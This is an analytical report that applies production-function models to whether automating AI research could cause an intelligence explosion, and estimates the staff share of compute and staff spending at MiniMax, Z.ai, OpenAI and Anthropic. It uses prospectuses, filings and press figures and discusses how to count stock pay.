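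Davidson answers that labs might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, which would raise x. He adds that the world's AI compute can support fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total compute supply, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This counts against the view that progress is strictly proportional to the number of such experiments. It is weaker evidence against a less than proportional dependence, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and they may have become better at extrapolating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* leaves open whether experiments must grow with frontier runs, and says more data is needed to settle it.

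Davidson's most direct objection is that the ceilings are too low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited cognitive labour, he finds a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. If compute and labour have equal weights, a ceiling of at least 10 requires a σ of at least 0.77. If compute has a 75% share, σ must be at least 0.89.

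*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes a related argument that progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, so a tenfold increase could plausibly have a large effect too. This inference is weaker than it seems, because cutting labour can have a much larger effect than adding it. For the lab with a 25% staff share and a σ of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth would reduce effort by 69%, while multiplying it by ten would add only 29%. It also wouldn't be a strange coincidence for labs to be near the point where extra labour stops helping much, because a lab that minimises costs won't pay for far more of one complementary input than it can use.

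Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He argues that a ceiling would matter little at first in that range. With equal weights, ten times more labour gives 2.8 times the effort if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times if it is 0. But with a thousand times more labour, effort is three times higher if ρ is 0 than if it is −0.2, and with a hundred thousand times more, it is sixteen times higher. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

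### The case against CES

The history of AI is hard to reconcile with a CES function with a low σ. By a rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025, while research labour grew by three or four, so compute per researcher rose at least ten-thousandfold. If σ were 0.71 and compute and labour had started with equal elasticities, the labour elasticity would now be about 0.98, and extra compute would add almost nothing to research output. Labs that minimised their costs would then spend nearly everything on staff, but actual labs spend heavily on compute and want more.

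Defenders of a low σ can use the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead of compute, since that number has not grown as compute has. If chips become ten times cheaper while each experiment needs a hundred times more computation, an experiment costs ten times more. With σ at 0.5 and spending split evenly at first, the staff share then falls to 24%, even though the inputs are complements. A CES function with a low σ can therefore fit a falling staff share, but whether the inputs look like complements then depends on which measure is used. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ indicate substitutes with one measure and complements with the other.

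Another objection is that CES is static. It combines the compute and labour available at one moment into research effort at that moment, whereas a feedback loop in software depends on how ideas accumulate and make the same chips and researchers more productive later. One can include this effect by replacing F(K, L) with F(A^a · K, A^b · L), where A is the quality of the algorithms. The exponent a measures how strongly algorithmic improvements increase the useful work from a fixed stock of chips, and b measures how strongly they enlarge the AI workforce.

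If F is Cobb-Douglas, progress accelerates when φ + λ(a·ε_K + b·ε_L) exceeds 1, where ε_K and ε_L are the elasticities of compute and labour. If F is CES with σ below 1, the input that improves more slowly eventually limits effort, and the condition becomes φ + λ·min(a, b) > 1. Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.75, b is 1 and compute's elasticity is 0.75. If better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need, a is 0, and the sum is 0.69 for Cobb-Douglas and 0.5 for CES, so progress slows down in both. If a is 1, the sum is 1.25 in both and progress accelerates. In this example, whether better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need matters more than σ. Slow improvement in either input is still much more damaging when σ is low. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, a is 0.

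*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as many tasks, some of which only people can do, rather than as two inputs with fixed weights. Because the tasks are complements, the human-only ones limit how much research can be done even if AI labour is unlimited. The limit is (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human staff could do alone, where α is the share of tasks AI can perform and σ now describes substitution between tasks. At the paper's σ of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. Human labour can therefore be binding at one stage of automation and hardly matter at a later one, even if σ stays the same. The model leaves out experiment compute, which could impose a separate limit.

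Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right production function, because it depends on how much greater intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people. They propose to measure directly how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and to keep measuring as the models improve. This avoids choosing between CES and its alternatives. But it measures the effect of slightly better AI at the current mix of inputs, so a lab could record large gains for years and still have little warning of a ceiling.

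## What company accounts show about compute and staff spending

Calculating a company's staff share requires figures for its pay and compute spending over the same period. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs that develop large language models, have disclosed both. OpenAI and Anthropic spend far more, but the totals reported for their latest periods give only an upper limit on the staff share. Even an upper limit is hard to set for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

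### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in January 2026, which required them to publish detailed prospectuses. Epoch AI used these to divide each company's costs into R&D compute, inference, staff and everything else. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Staff therefore accounted for 25% of combined spending on R&D compute and staff at MiniMax, and 28% at Z.ai.

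Including inference spending lowers the share to 21% at MiniMax, which spent $38 million on it, and to 27% at Z.ai, which spent $9 million. The change is small because neither company had much business. MiniMax's costs were about six times its revenue and Z.ai's nearly twelve times, so their accounts resemble a pure research organisation's more than a bigger lab's would.

The staff figures still include pay for people who do no research, such as sales and office staff. If a third of the pay went to them, the staff share for research alone would be 18% at MiniMax and 21% at Z.ai. The remaining costs, $86 million at MiniMax and $48 million at Z.ai, could include some research inputs, such as purchased data.

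Shares of 25% and 28% are close to the lower of the two staff shares that Epoch AI found for OpenAI in 2024, but that may be a coincidence. Z.ai spent about $31 million a month on R&D compute and MiniMax about $16 million, while Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 is about $340 million a month. Wages and chip prices also differ between China and the United States, and without knowing σ, we can't tell whether to adjust the Chinese figures up or down before applying them to an American lab.

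### Anthropic

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 relies on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Late that year, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection was $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported $4.1 billion for training models, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute. A reported gross margin of 40% implies another $2.7 billion for inference, if compute is the only cost of serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and all other costs. Even if all of it went to staff, staff would account for 41% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute, or 30% if inference compute is included.

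Epoch AI calls this estimate somewhat speculative, but the compute part fits what Anthropic later disclosed in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Sacra, an investment research firm, draws on the filing in its profile *Anthropic* and puts compute and infrastructure expense at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. To reach Epoch AI's full-year total of $6.8 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend $2.4 billion in the last quarter. That is plausible, since it had averaged $1.5 billion a quarter until then and spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

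Anthropic's compute spending continued to climb through 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter and describes compute as the company's largest operating expense. Compute spending reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to $18.8 billion. These figures come from the company itself, but quarterly results in such filings are normally unaudited.

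Anthropic's operating expenses other than compute set an upper limit on its staff spending in 2026. Its revenue of $33.2 billion plus its operating loss of $1.3 billion gives total operating expenses of $34.5 billion. Subtracting compute and the $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations leaves $13.7 billion. If Anthropic had spent all of that on staff, the staff share would have been 42%, counting all compute. The net loss of $104.0 billion over the nine months is unsuitable for this calculation because $94.3 billion of it was a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which paid for no research.

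The true share is probably far lower, because the $13.7 billion also covers marketing, legal work and every other cost. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), an anonymous web page and so a weak source, puts Anthropic's headcount at roughly 5,000 in the middle of the year. With that many employees, the staff share could reach its third-quarter limit of 36% only if the average employee cost about $4.5 million a year. If the average were $1 million, the share would be 11%.

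The upper limit on the staff share is even higher if only R&D compute counts. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers accounted for less than a third of compute spending in the first half of 2026. If all the rest went to R&D, R&D compute spending was at least $6.0 billion, compared with $8.0 billion of costs other than compute. The staff share could then be as high as 57%.

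The rise in the limit from 30% in 2025 to 42% in 2026 does not show that staff became more important. Anthropic's costs other than compute were about $3.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2025. The company was growing fast, but a fourfold jump in the quarterly rate suggests that the two sources also cover different costs. Companies often leave stock pay out of projections like the one The Information saw. If Anthropic did so, staff may have cost more than $2.9 billion in 2025, and the limits of 41% and 30% for that year are too low.

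Later figures may be harder to compare with these. Anthropic has mostly rented compute from cloud companies, so it records the cost as an operating expense when it uses the chips. It is now arranging dedicated data centres under its Anthropic Direct programme, for which Forlini reports rent payments of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Under US accounting rules, companies treat some leases as purchases on credit and record the interest outside operating expenses. If Anthropic's new leases are treated this way, the compute line will understate the full cost, and a staff share based on it will be too high.

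### OpenAI and xAI

The budget behind Epoch AI's estimate of the compute elasticity gives a staff share of 41% for 2024, but it includes the whole company's salaries and only part of its R&D compute. Epoch AI's broader calculation gives 25%.

OpenAI's spending in 2025 was much larger. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company spent $34 billion in total, against $13 billion in revenue. About $19 billion went on R&D and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. These categories group spending by purpose, so the R&D figure includes both researchers' salaries and the chips for their experiments. The reported figures don't include a total for staff.

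The compute total has to come from another source. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This implies that it spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025, or half of all its spending. OpenAI could have spent at most the other $17 billion on staff, so its staff share was at most about 51%, counting all compute.

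OpenAI's R&D spending also exceeded its estimated compute spending by about $2 billion. R&D must therefore have included at least that much for staff, data and other inputs, and probably much more, since OpenAI used a good part of its compute to serve customers. The exact gap is unreliable because the compute estimate is based on an approximate ratio of 2026 to 2025 spending. If compute spending in 2026 were only 2.6 times the 2025 level, the 2025 figure would be $19 billion and there would be no gap.

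By the figures above, compute was about half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 and 55% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026. Muppidi reports a higher share in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*, saying that compute makes up the vast majority of costs at both companies. A likely reason for the difference is that Muppidi relies on internal projections, which may leave out stock pay and other non-cash costs.

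xAI's costs are harder to isolate because its parent company is also a landlord. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to use up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, attributes SpaceX's first profit as a public company to its AI business. A cost total for that business would mix the chips xAI uses for research with those it rents to a competitor. SpaceX also owns its chips, so its books show their historical cost rather than the market rent. A staff share for xAI would need its own payroll and a record of which chips it used.

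The table lists the usable figures. Those marked "at most" are upper limits, calculated by counting every cost except compute and the 2026 donation charge as staff spending.

| Company and period | Type of source | Compute | Staff | Staff share, R&D compute | Staff share, all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Prospectus | $142m R&D, $38m inference | $48m | 25% | 21% |
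| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Prospectus | $183m R&D, $9m inference | $72m | 28% | 27% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Outside estimate from press reports | $1.0bn, research only | $0.7bn, salaries only | 41% | no figure |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Press report of spending, outside estimate of compute | About $17bn in total | At most $17bn | no figure | At most 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Outside estimate from press reports | $4.1bn R&D, $2.7bn inference | At most $2.9bn | At most 41% | At most 30% |
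| Anthropic, first three quarters of 2026 | Share-offering filing | $18.8bn in total | At most $13.7bn | no figure | At most 42% |

### Growth in compute spending and headcount

Growth rates also provide evidence about the staff share, without requiring a breakdown of costs. In Epoch AI's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The filing shows a similar increase, with spending in the first nine months of 2026 at 4.3 times that of the same months in 2025.

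Some of the recent growth in Anthropic's compute spending reflects higher prices. About half of its compute bill in the third quarter was for expensive short-term capacity, so the amount of compute it used grew more slowly than the bill. Most of the next year's growth is already under contract. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, which are mainly for compute and infrastructure, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic spent roughly $21 billion on compute in the 12 months through September 2026, a figure that uses Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025.

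Headcount has grown more slowly, although estimates of the rate differ. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates from Epoch AI's data that headcount grows 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic, while its own estimates are twofold and 2.4-fold. The difference comes partly from market research firms, which do not publish their methods and often count more employees than the press reports that Epoch AI uses. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers for OpenAI.

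Older counts support the faster rate for Anthropic. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February of that year to 770. If Anthropic did have about 5,000 employees by mid-2026, its headcount grew about threefold a year from the end of 2023.

Compute spending per employee is rising 1.3- to 1.7-fold a year at Anthropic and 1.5- to 1.8-fold at OpenAI, calculated by dividing the growth rate of compute spending by that of headcount. Anthropic's spending rose from roughly $2 million per employee in 2023 to about $8 million at the annualized rate of the third quarter of 2026. These figures cover all employees and all compute. A lab that gains many customers needs more chips to serve them and more sales staff, so compute spending per researcher may have changed at a different rate.

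Whether the staff share fell depends on how pay changed. If a lab starts with a staff share of 25% and its average cost per employee stays the same, a 1.3-fold rise in compute spending per employee over a year lowers the share to 20%, and a 1.8-fold rise lowers it to 16%. To keep the share at 25%, the average cost per employee would have to rise by 30% to 80% a year. Salaries rarely grow that fast across a whole company, but much of the pay at these labs comes in stock, and investors valued Anthropic about five times as highly in May 2026 as in September 2025.

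## Separating experiments from final training runs and product inference

Salaries made up about 41% of OpenAI's combined spending on salaries and compute in 2024 if compute includes only the $1 billion that OpenAI reportedly recorded as research compute, and about 12% if it includes all R&D compute, which Epoch AI estimates at $5 billion for that year. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts employee salaries at $700 million, based on reporting by The Information.

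### OpenAI's $1 billion and $5 billion

The press reports behind both compute figures list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI probably spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumes the cost was spread over two years, so it puts actual spending at $2 billion and adds the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for R&D compute. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years instead, R&D compute was $6 billion and the staff share was 10%.

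Adding the training compute makes sense because OpenAI seems to have used much of it for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs for OpenAI's released models cost only about $0.5 billion. By that estimate, about $2.5 billion of what OpenAI called training produced no released model. Unless the estimate is several times too low, the $1 billion figure leaves out most of the compute OpenAI used for experiments.

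The table keeps staff spending at $700 million and changes only the compute.

| Compute counted, OpenAI 2024 | Amount | Staff share |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute as recorded that year | $1.0bn | 41% |
| Research compute before amortisation | $2.0bn | 26% |
| R&D compute without final training runs | $4.5bn | 13% |
| All R&D compute | $5.0bn | 12% |
| R&D compute and inference | $6.8bn | 9% |

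Epoch AI's elasticity estimate of 0.67 is the average of two compute shares, one of which uses the $1 billion compute figure. Using $5 billion instead would raise that share from 59% to 88% and the average to about 0.81. These higher numbers would be too high, though, because the $700 million for staff leaves out stock pay.

The underlying reports are imperfect too. They draw on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI finds the totals plausible because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue and large losses, which fits compute spending of around $6 billion. The inference figure excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Sevilla and colleagues cite a higher figure of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting, but with that figure the staff share in the last row is still about 9%.

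### How to estimate the cost of final runs

No lab publishes the cost of all its final training runs, so Denain and Wu estimate it from the models each lab releases. They match a company's reported R&D compute spending over a year to the models it released over a year that starts one quarter later, since a lab pays for most of the work on a model before its release. For MiniMax, they compare spending from the last quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

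The next step is to find how many floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, each model took. Denain and Wu use Epoch AI's database of models, and where a company has disclosed too little they work with a range. They then convert operations into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, which is 989 trillion for the Nvidia H800 in the number format Denain and Wu assume for most models. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves, and they put it at 15% to 35% for pretraining. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million. At 35% and $1.50 it costs $1.2 million, and at 15% and $3 it costs $5.6 million.

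To include this uncertainty in the result, they repeat the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. Each repetition uses the same price and utilisation for all of a company's models. If they drew these separately for each model, high and low errors would partly cancel and the final range would be too narrow.

For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, than about the number of operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give about $390 million, compared with roughly $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs, so the result for OpenAI depends mostly on one model.

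Final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs, because these companies can copy methods that others have found to work. MiniMax's share fits this expectation but Z.ai's does not, so data from these three companies can't show whether the expectation is correct.

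The MiniMax figure is the least certain. One video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers the share to about 12%. The spending total may also be too small. Denain and Wu use $141 million for four quarters, whereas Epoch AI has $142 million for just the last three. If the first quarter cost another $30 million, final runs would be about 19% of the total. Z.ai's share could also be too high, because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware it owns.

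These percentages are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations could be quite different. Chips used for experiments stand idle between runs, and some jobs fail or need debugging, while engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. Suppose OpenAI's final runs achieved 35% utilisation and the rest of its R&D only 15%. Final runs would then account for 20% of the operations, although they made up 9.6% of the spending. Dollars are the right unit for calculating staff's share of spending, since the lab pays for idle chips too. But measuring how much experimentation a lab carried out requires counting operations, and converting dollars to operations at the utilisation of a final run would overstate the amount.

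### Anthropic's split between R&D and customers

Anthropic's 2026 filing combines spending on research and on serving customers in one line, "compute and infrastructure expense". Sacra warns that comparing this line with revenue does not give a gross margin, because it includes more than the expense of serving customers. The line may also include some equipment other than AI chips. Spending on such equipment seems to be small at OpenAI, where Sevilla and colleagues add $0.2 billion for servers, networking and similar items to $4.1 billion of inference compute.

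Downing's figure for the share of this line that went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, less than a third, is an estimate. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, discusses a margin of 85%. If that is what remains of revenue after paying for the compute to serve customers, and it held throughout the half-year, serving cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the $8.9 billion total, which is also under a third. R&D would have taken the other $6.5 billion. However, the two figures may define the cost of serving in the same way, and a margin that left out free users would understate that cost.

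The share of compute spending that goes to R&D can change quickly. At OpenAI it was about 74% in 2024, but Epoch AI finds a roughly even split between R&D and inference in 2025. Anthropic's R&D share may have risen from 60% in 2025 to more than two-thirds in the first half of 2026, although the 2025 figure is Epoch AI's estimate from press reports and the later one comes from the filing. The share may have changed again in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought extra short-term compute to meet customer demand.

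If staff spending is measured as a share of spending on staff and all compute, the share falls as inference grows, even if research stays the same. Suppose a lab spends $20 on staff for every $80 on R&D compute. If inference is 26% of its compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the staff share is 16%. If sales grow until inference is half of its compute, the share falls to 11%. When only R&D compute is counted, the share is 20% in both cases.

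Comparing compute spending with revenue doesn't show how much compute went to research and how much to inference. Parekh calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Cheaper inference, higher prices for customers, or research spending that grew more slowly than sales would each lower this ratio.

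### Compute that fits more than one category

Dividing compute by purpose requires a rule for mixed cases. One possible rule counts compute as R&D, rather than product inference, if a lab would stop buying it after giving up research but continuing to sell its current models. Within R&D, compute counts toward final training runs if the lab would still need it even if it already knew the recipe for its next model. The rest counts as experiments.

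A large run that the lab never releases is R&D by the first test and an experiment by the second, since a lab that knew the outcome would not have started it. This classification is a problem because it depends on a decision made after the money is spent. If OpenAI had not released GPT-4.5, it would have used the same compute, but final runs would have fallen from 9.6% of its R&D compute to about 2%. The staff share excluding final runs would have fallen only from 13% to 12%. A lab may also sell a model privately without announcing it. Denain and Wu leave such models out of their final runs but doubt that this affects the results much.

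Synthetic data is harder to classify. Denain and Wu count the compute that generates it as R&D outside the final run. But a lab that already knew its recipe would still need the data, so the compute used to generate the data for a released model arguably belongs with the final run. Compute used to test different ways of generating data belongs with experiments. Reclassifying the compute doesn't change the staff share if all R&D compute is counted, but it can change the share a lot if only experimental compute is counted.

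The data can also come from another company's models. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's chips generated those answers, and Anthropic would presumably count that compute as product inference. MiniMax used the answers as an input to research, but its R&D compute bill would not include the compute that produced them. A company that gets data this way therefore appears to need less compute for its research than it does.

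Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, so an analyst who classified compute by the type of operation would wrongly count it as product inference. Suppose a lab spends 25 on staff and 100 on R&D compute, 30 of which generates answers for reinforcement learning. Leaving out that 30 would raise the calculated staff share of total spending from 20% to 26%. The cost of reinforcement learning is also hard to estimate from outside. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, and the same number of operations costs twenty times as much at 1% as at 20%. For OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model.

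When a lab trains on its users' conversations, the same computation serves a customer and produces research data. If the lab would have answered the user anyway, only the extra cost of storing and filtering the conversation is R&D. The case is less clear if the lab offers free access partly to collect data. OpenAI spent about $4 billion serving free users in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues, who regard free access as the company's main form of advertising. They suspect that OpenAI included this compute in sales and marketing, which would explain why reported spending there jumped from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025. The same spending could count as inference, marketing or research, and no accounting rule can determine how much of the $4 billion OpenAI would have spent for the data alone.

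The time a cluster sits idle between experiments is part of the cost of those experiments, since a researcher who needs it on short notice can't keep it fully busy. Chips that a lab reserves for customers who don't come are a cost of the product business. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its revenue is "primarily consumption-based" and that long-term contracts don't cover much of it. If demand fell short, Anthropic could give the spare chips to its researchers.

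R&D compute would then rise without any decision to favour compute over staff. Suppose a lab spends 25 on staff, 60 on R&D compute and 40 on chips for customers, and a quarter of the customer chips become available for research. If those chips are valued at contract prices, the staff share of R&D spending falls from 29% to 26%. That fall would not show that compute had become more important to research, because the shadow price of the spare chips may be far below the contract price.

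### Whether a final run is also an experiment

A final run resembles production in that the lab follows a recipe it has already tested and gets something to sell. OpenAI's finances support this comparison. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that its products earned about $2 billion in gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its main model, and that it spent around $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the launch. If final runs took a tenth of that spending, the same share they took of R&D compute in 2024, they cost about $0.5 billion. The gross profit was four times that amount, so OpenAI could justify the final runs as products alone. The rest of the R&D needed longer-term benefits to justify it, such as knowledge the company could use to build later models.

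Still, a lab learns things from a final run that it can't learn otherwise, because the run is often the only test of the whole recipe at full scale. Its faults and surprises shape the next model, and the finished model may generate data for its successors. Similarly, Sevilla and colleagues find no clean way to assign R&D costs to GPT-5, because it built on earlier reasoning models and on experiments that may have failed. A final run is probably best treated as both production and research, with part of its cost counted as research.

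For the companies with data, the staff share depends little on what fraction of each final run is counted. Leaving out final runs raises the staff share from 12% to 13% at OpenAI, from 25% to 30% at MiniMax and from 28% to 31% at Z.ai. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures assume that the final-run percentages also apply to the slightly different periods their staff figures cover. Replacing OpenAI's recorded research compute with all its R&D compute has a much larger effect, lowering the staff share from 41% to 12%.

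Whether to count the final run matters more for a team that mostly carries out a known recipe. SmolLM3's main run took 63% of the GPU-hours that Hugging Face counted. If a team with that split spent 25% of its budget on staff and the rest on compute, excluding the final run would raise its staff share to almost half. Separating final runs from experiments also matters when researchers infer a lab's experiment compute from the size of its released models, because R&D compute cost about ten times as much as final runs at OpenAI but only about four times as much at MiniMax.

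## Counting staff pay that comes as stock

The $700 million that OpenAI spent on salaries in 2024 leaves out the stock it gave employees. At the leading labs, stock can be worth more than cash pay, so an estimate of staff's share of spending that counts only salaries may be several times too low. But stock is hard to price because its value can change a lot between the day a lab promises it and the day an employee owns it.

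### How a grant becomes an expense

A typical stock grant vests over four years, so the employee comes to own it in instalments and loses any unvested part by leaving. Accountants estimate the grant's total value on the day the company makes it (its grant-date fair value) and spread that amount over the vesting period. They don't revise the estimate when the share price changes, unless the company must settle the award in cash.

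Suppose a researcher has a salary of $400,000 and a $1 million stock grant that vests evenly over four years. The company records $650,000 a year, which is the salary plus $250,000 of stock. If its shares then rise fivefold, the company still records $650,000 a year, although the stock vesting each year is worth $1.25 million and the year's package is worth $1.65 million.

The recorded cost also depends on the accounting method. Some companies treat each instalment as a separate grant and spread its cost from the grant date to its own vesting date, which moves much of the expense into the earlier years. Our researcher would then cost $921,000 in the first year and $463,000 in the fourth. International standards require this method, while US standards let companies choose between it and even spreading for ordinary grants. For the same pay, a lab with many recent hires would report a higher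 staff share under this method than under even spreading.

Private companies often add a condition that stock vests only if the company lists its shares or is sold. Under US practice, a company records no cost for such awards until that happens, then records the cost for all the employees' past work at once. If our researcher's grant had this condition and the company listed at the end of the third year, the accounts would show $400,000 in each of the first two years and about $1.34 million in the third. Staff's share of spending would jump that year, although the researcher's job had not changed.

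### Which figure is the price of labour

The argument for using the recorded $650,000 is that the lab and the researcher agreed to it. The lab could have offered an extra $250,000 a year in cash instead of stock, and the researcher could have invested it in shares. On this view, the later gain of $1 million a year is a return on early risk and is unrelated to the value of this year's research. Employees of start-ups that failed took the same risk and lost, so counting only the gains at successful ones would exaggerate what research labour costs.

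But the recorded figure can be years out of date. A colleague hired for the same job after the rise might need a $5 million grant, and the accounts would then show $1.65 million for the new researcher and $650,000 for the earlier one.

Using the current value avoids this. Shareholders give up stock that they could sell to outsiders for $1.25 million, just as a lab that keeps its own chips for research gives up what it could earn by renting them out. If we value chips at today's prices and labour at prices from three years ago, the staff share of spending comes out too low. The weakness of the current value is that the lab promised a fixed number of shares before the share price rose, and never decided that a year of this researcher's work was worth $1.65 million.

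The rule that links spending shares to elasticities requires the price of hiring one more researcher today, which is closer to what a rival would pay. If a rival would pay $900,000, roughly that much of the $1.65 million is pay for current work, and the other $750,000 is a return on early risk. If a rival would pay $2 million, the figure in the accounts and the current value both understate that price.

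In principle, rivals' offers are the best measure of what a researcher's work is worth, but outsiders see few of them. Unvested stock also makes such offers rarer, because a rival has to make up for the stock the researcher would lose by leaving. For example, a rival that values the work at $900,000 won't bid against a package worth $1.65 million.

The offers that become public are often extreme. TechSpot reports that Meta tried to recruit senior AI researchers and executives with nine-figure offers, a few of which reached $1 billion. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, which responded with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions. These sums aren't annual pay. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Someone who leaves that early normally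 forfeits most of the stock.

A practical substitute would be the average pay package of a lab's new hires, with stock valued at the grant date. Labs don't publish that figure, so analysts have to work with company totals.

### OpenAI's stock pay

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000, according to figures for investors that TechSpot describes. That is about $6 billion in total. The per-employee average was 34 times the typical amount at 18 other large technology companies before they went public, after adjusting for inflation. Stock compensation equaled 46% of OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at other companies before they went public.

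The average per employee depends on the date of the headcount. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's staff at 3,000 in mid-2025 and 4,000 at the end of the year. Dividing $6 billion by the mid-year number gives $2 million each.

They also use an average base salary of $310,000 and add 40% for benefits, which puts cash pay for 3,000 people at $1.3 billion. OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025, so staff made up 7% of its combined staff and compute spending without stock and 30% with it.

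The staff share is 30% only if the $6 billion in stock is the cost of one year's work. It probably is, since TechSpot compares it with other companies' annual stock pay. But Sevilla and colleagues describe it as the amount OpenAI awarded in 2025. If that is the full value of new four-year grants, only about $1.5 billion of it counts toward each year. The staff share would then be 14%, plus whatever stock was still vesting from earlier grants.

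OpenAI's audited accounts are consistent with the higher figure but can't confirm it. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026) gives the totals for each department but no line for stock pay. R&D cost $19.18 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron believes was most likely for training models. The remaining $8.59 billion covered research staff, compute from other suppliers, data and everything else, so research staff made up at most 45% of R&D spending.

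The accounts also suggest that the 12% staff share for 2024, which counted salaries and all R&D compute, is much too low. R&D cost $7.81 billion that year. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for R&D compute leaves about $2.8 billion, so the share including stock could have been as high as 36%.

OpenAI expects its stock compensation to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. If it rises from $6 billion to $9 billion in 2026 while compute spending rises from about $17 billion to $50 billion, it would still fall from 35% of compute spending to 18%.

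### Anthropic's stock pay and donation matching

Anthropic's filing includes its personnel expense, so we can replace the earlier upper limits on its staff share with actual figures. Kabir reports $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month. Stock made up $1.07 billion of this, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Compute cost $9.9 billion that quarter, so the staff share was 15% with stock and 6% without it, compared with the earlier upper limit of 36%.

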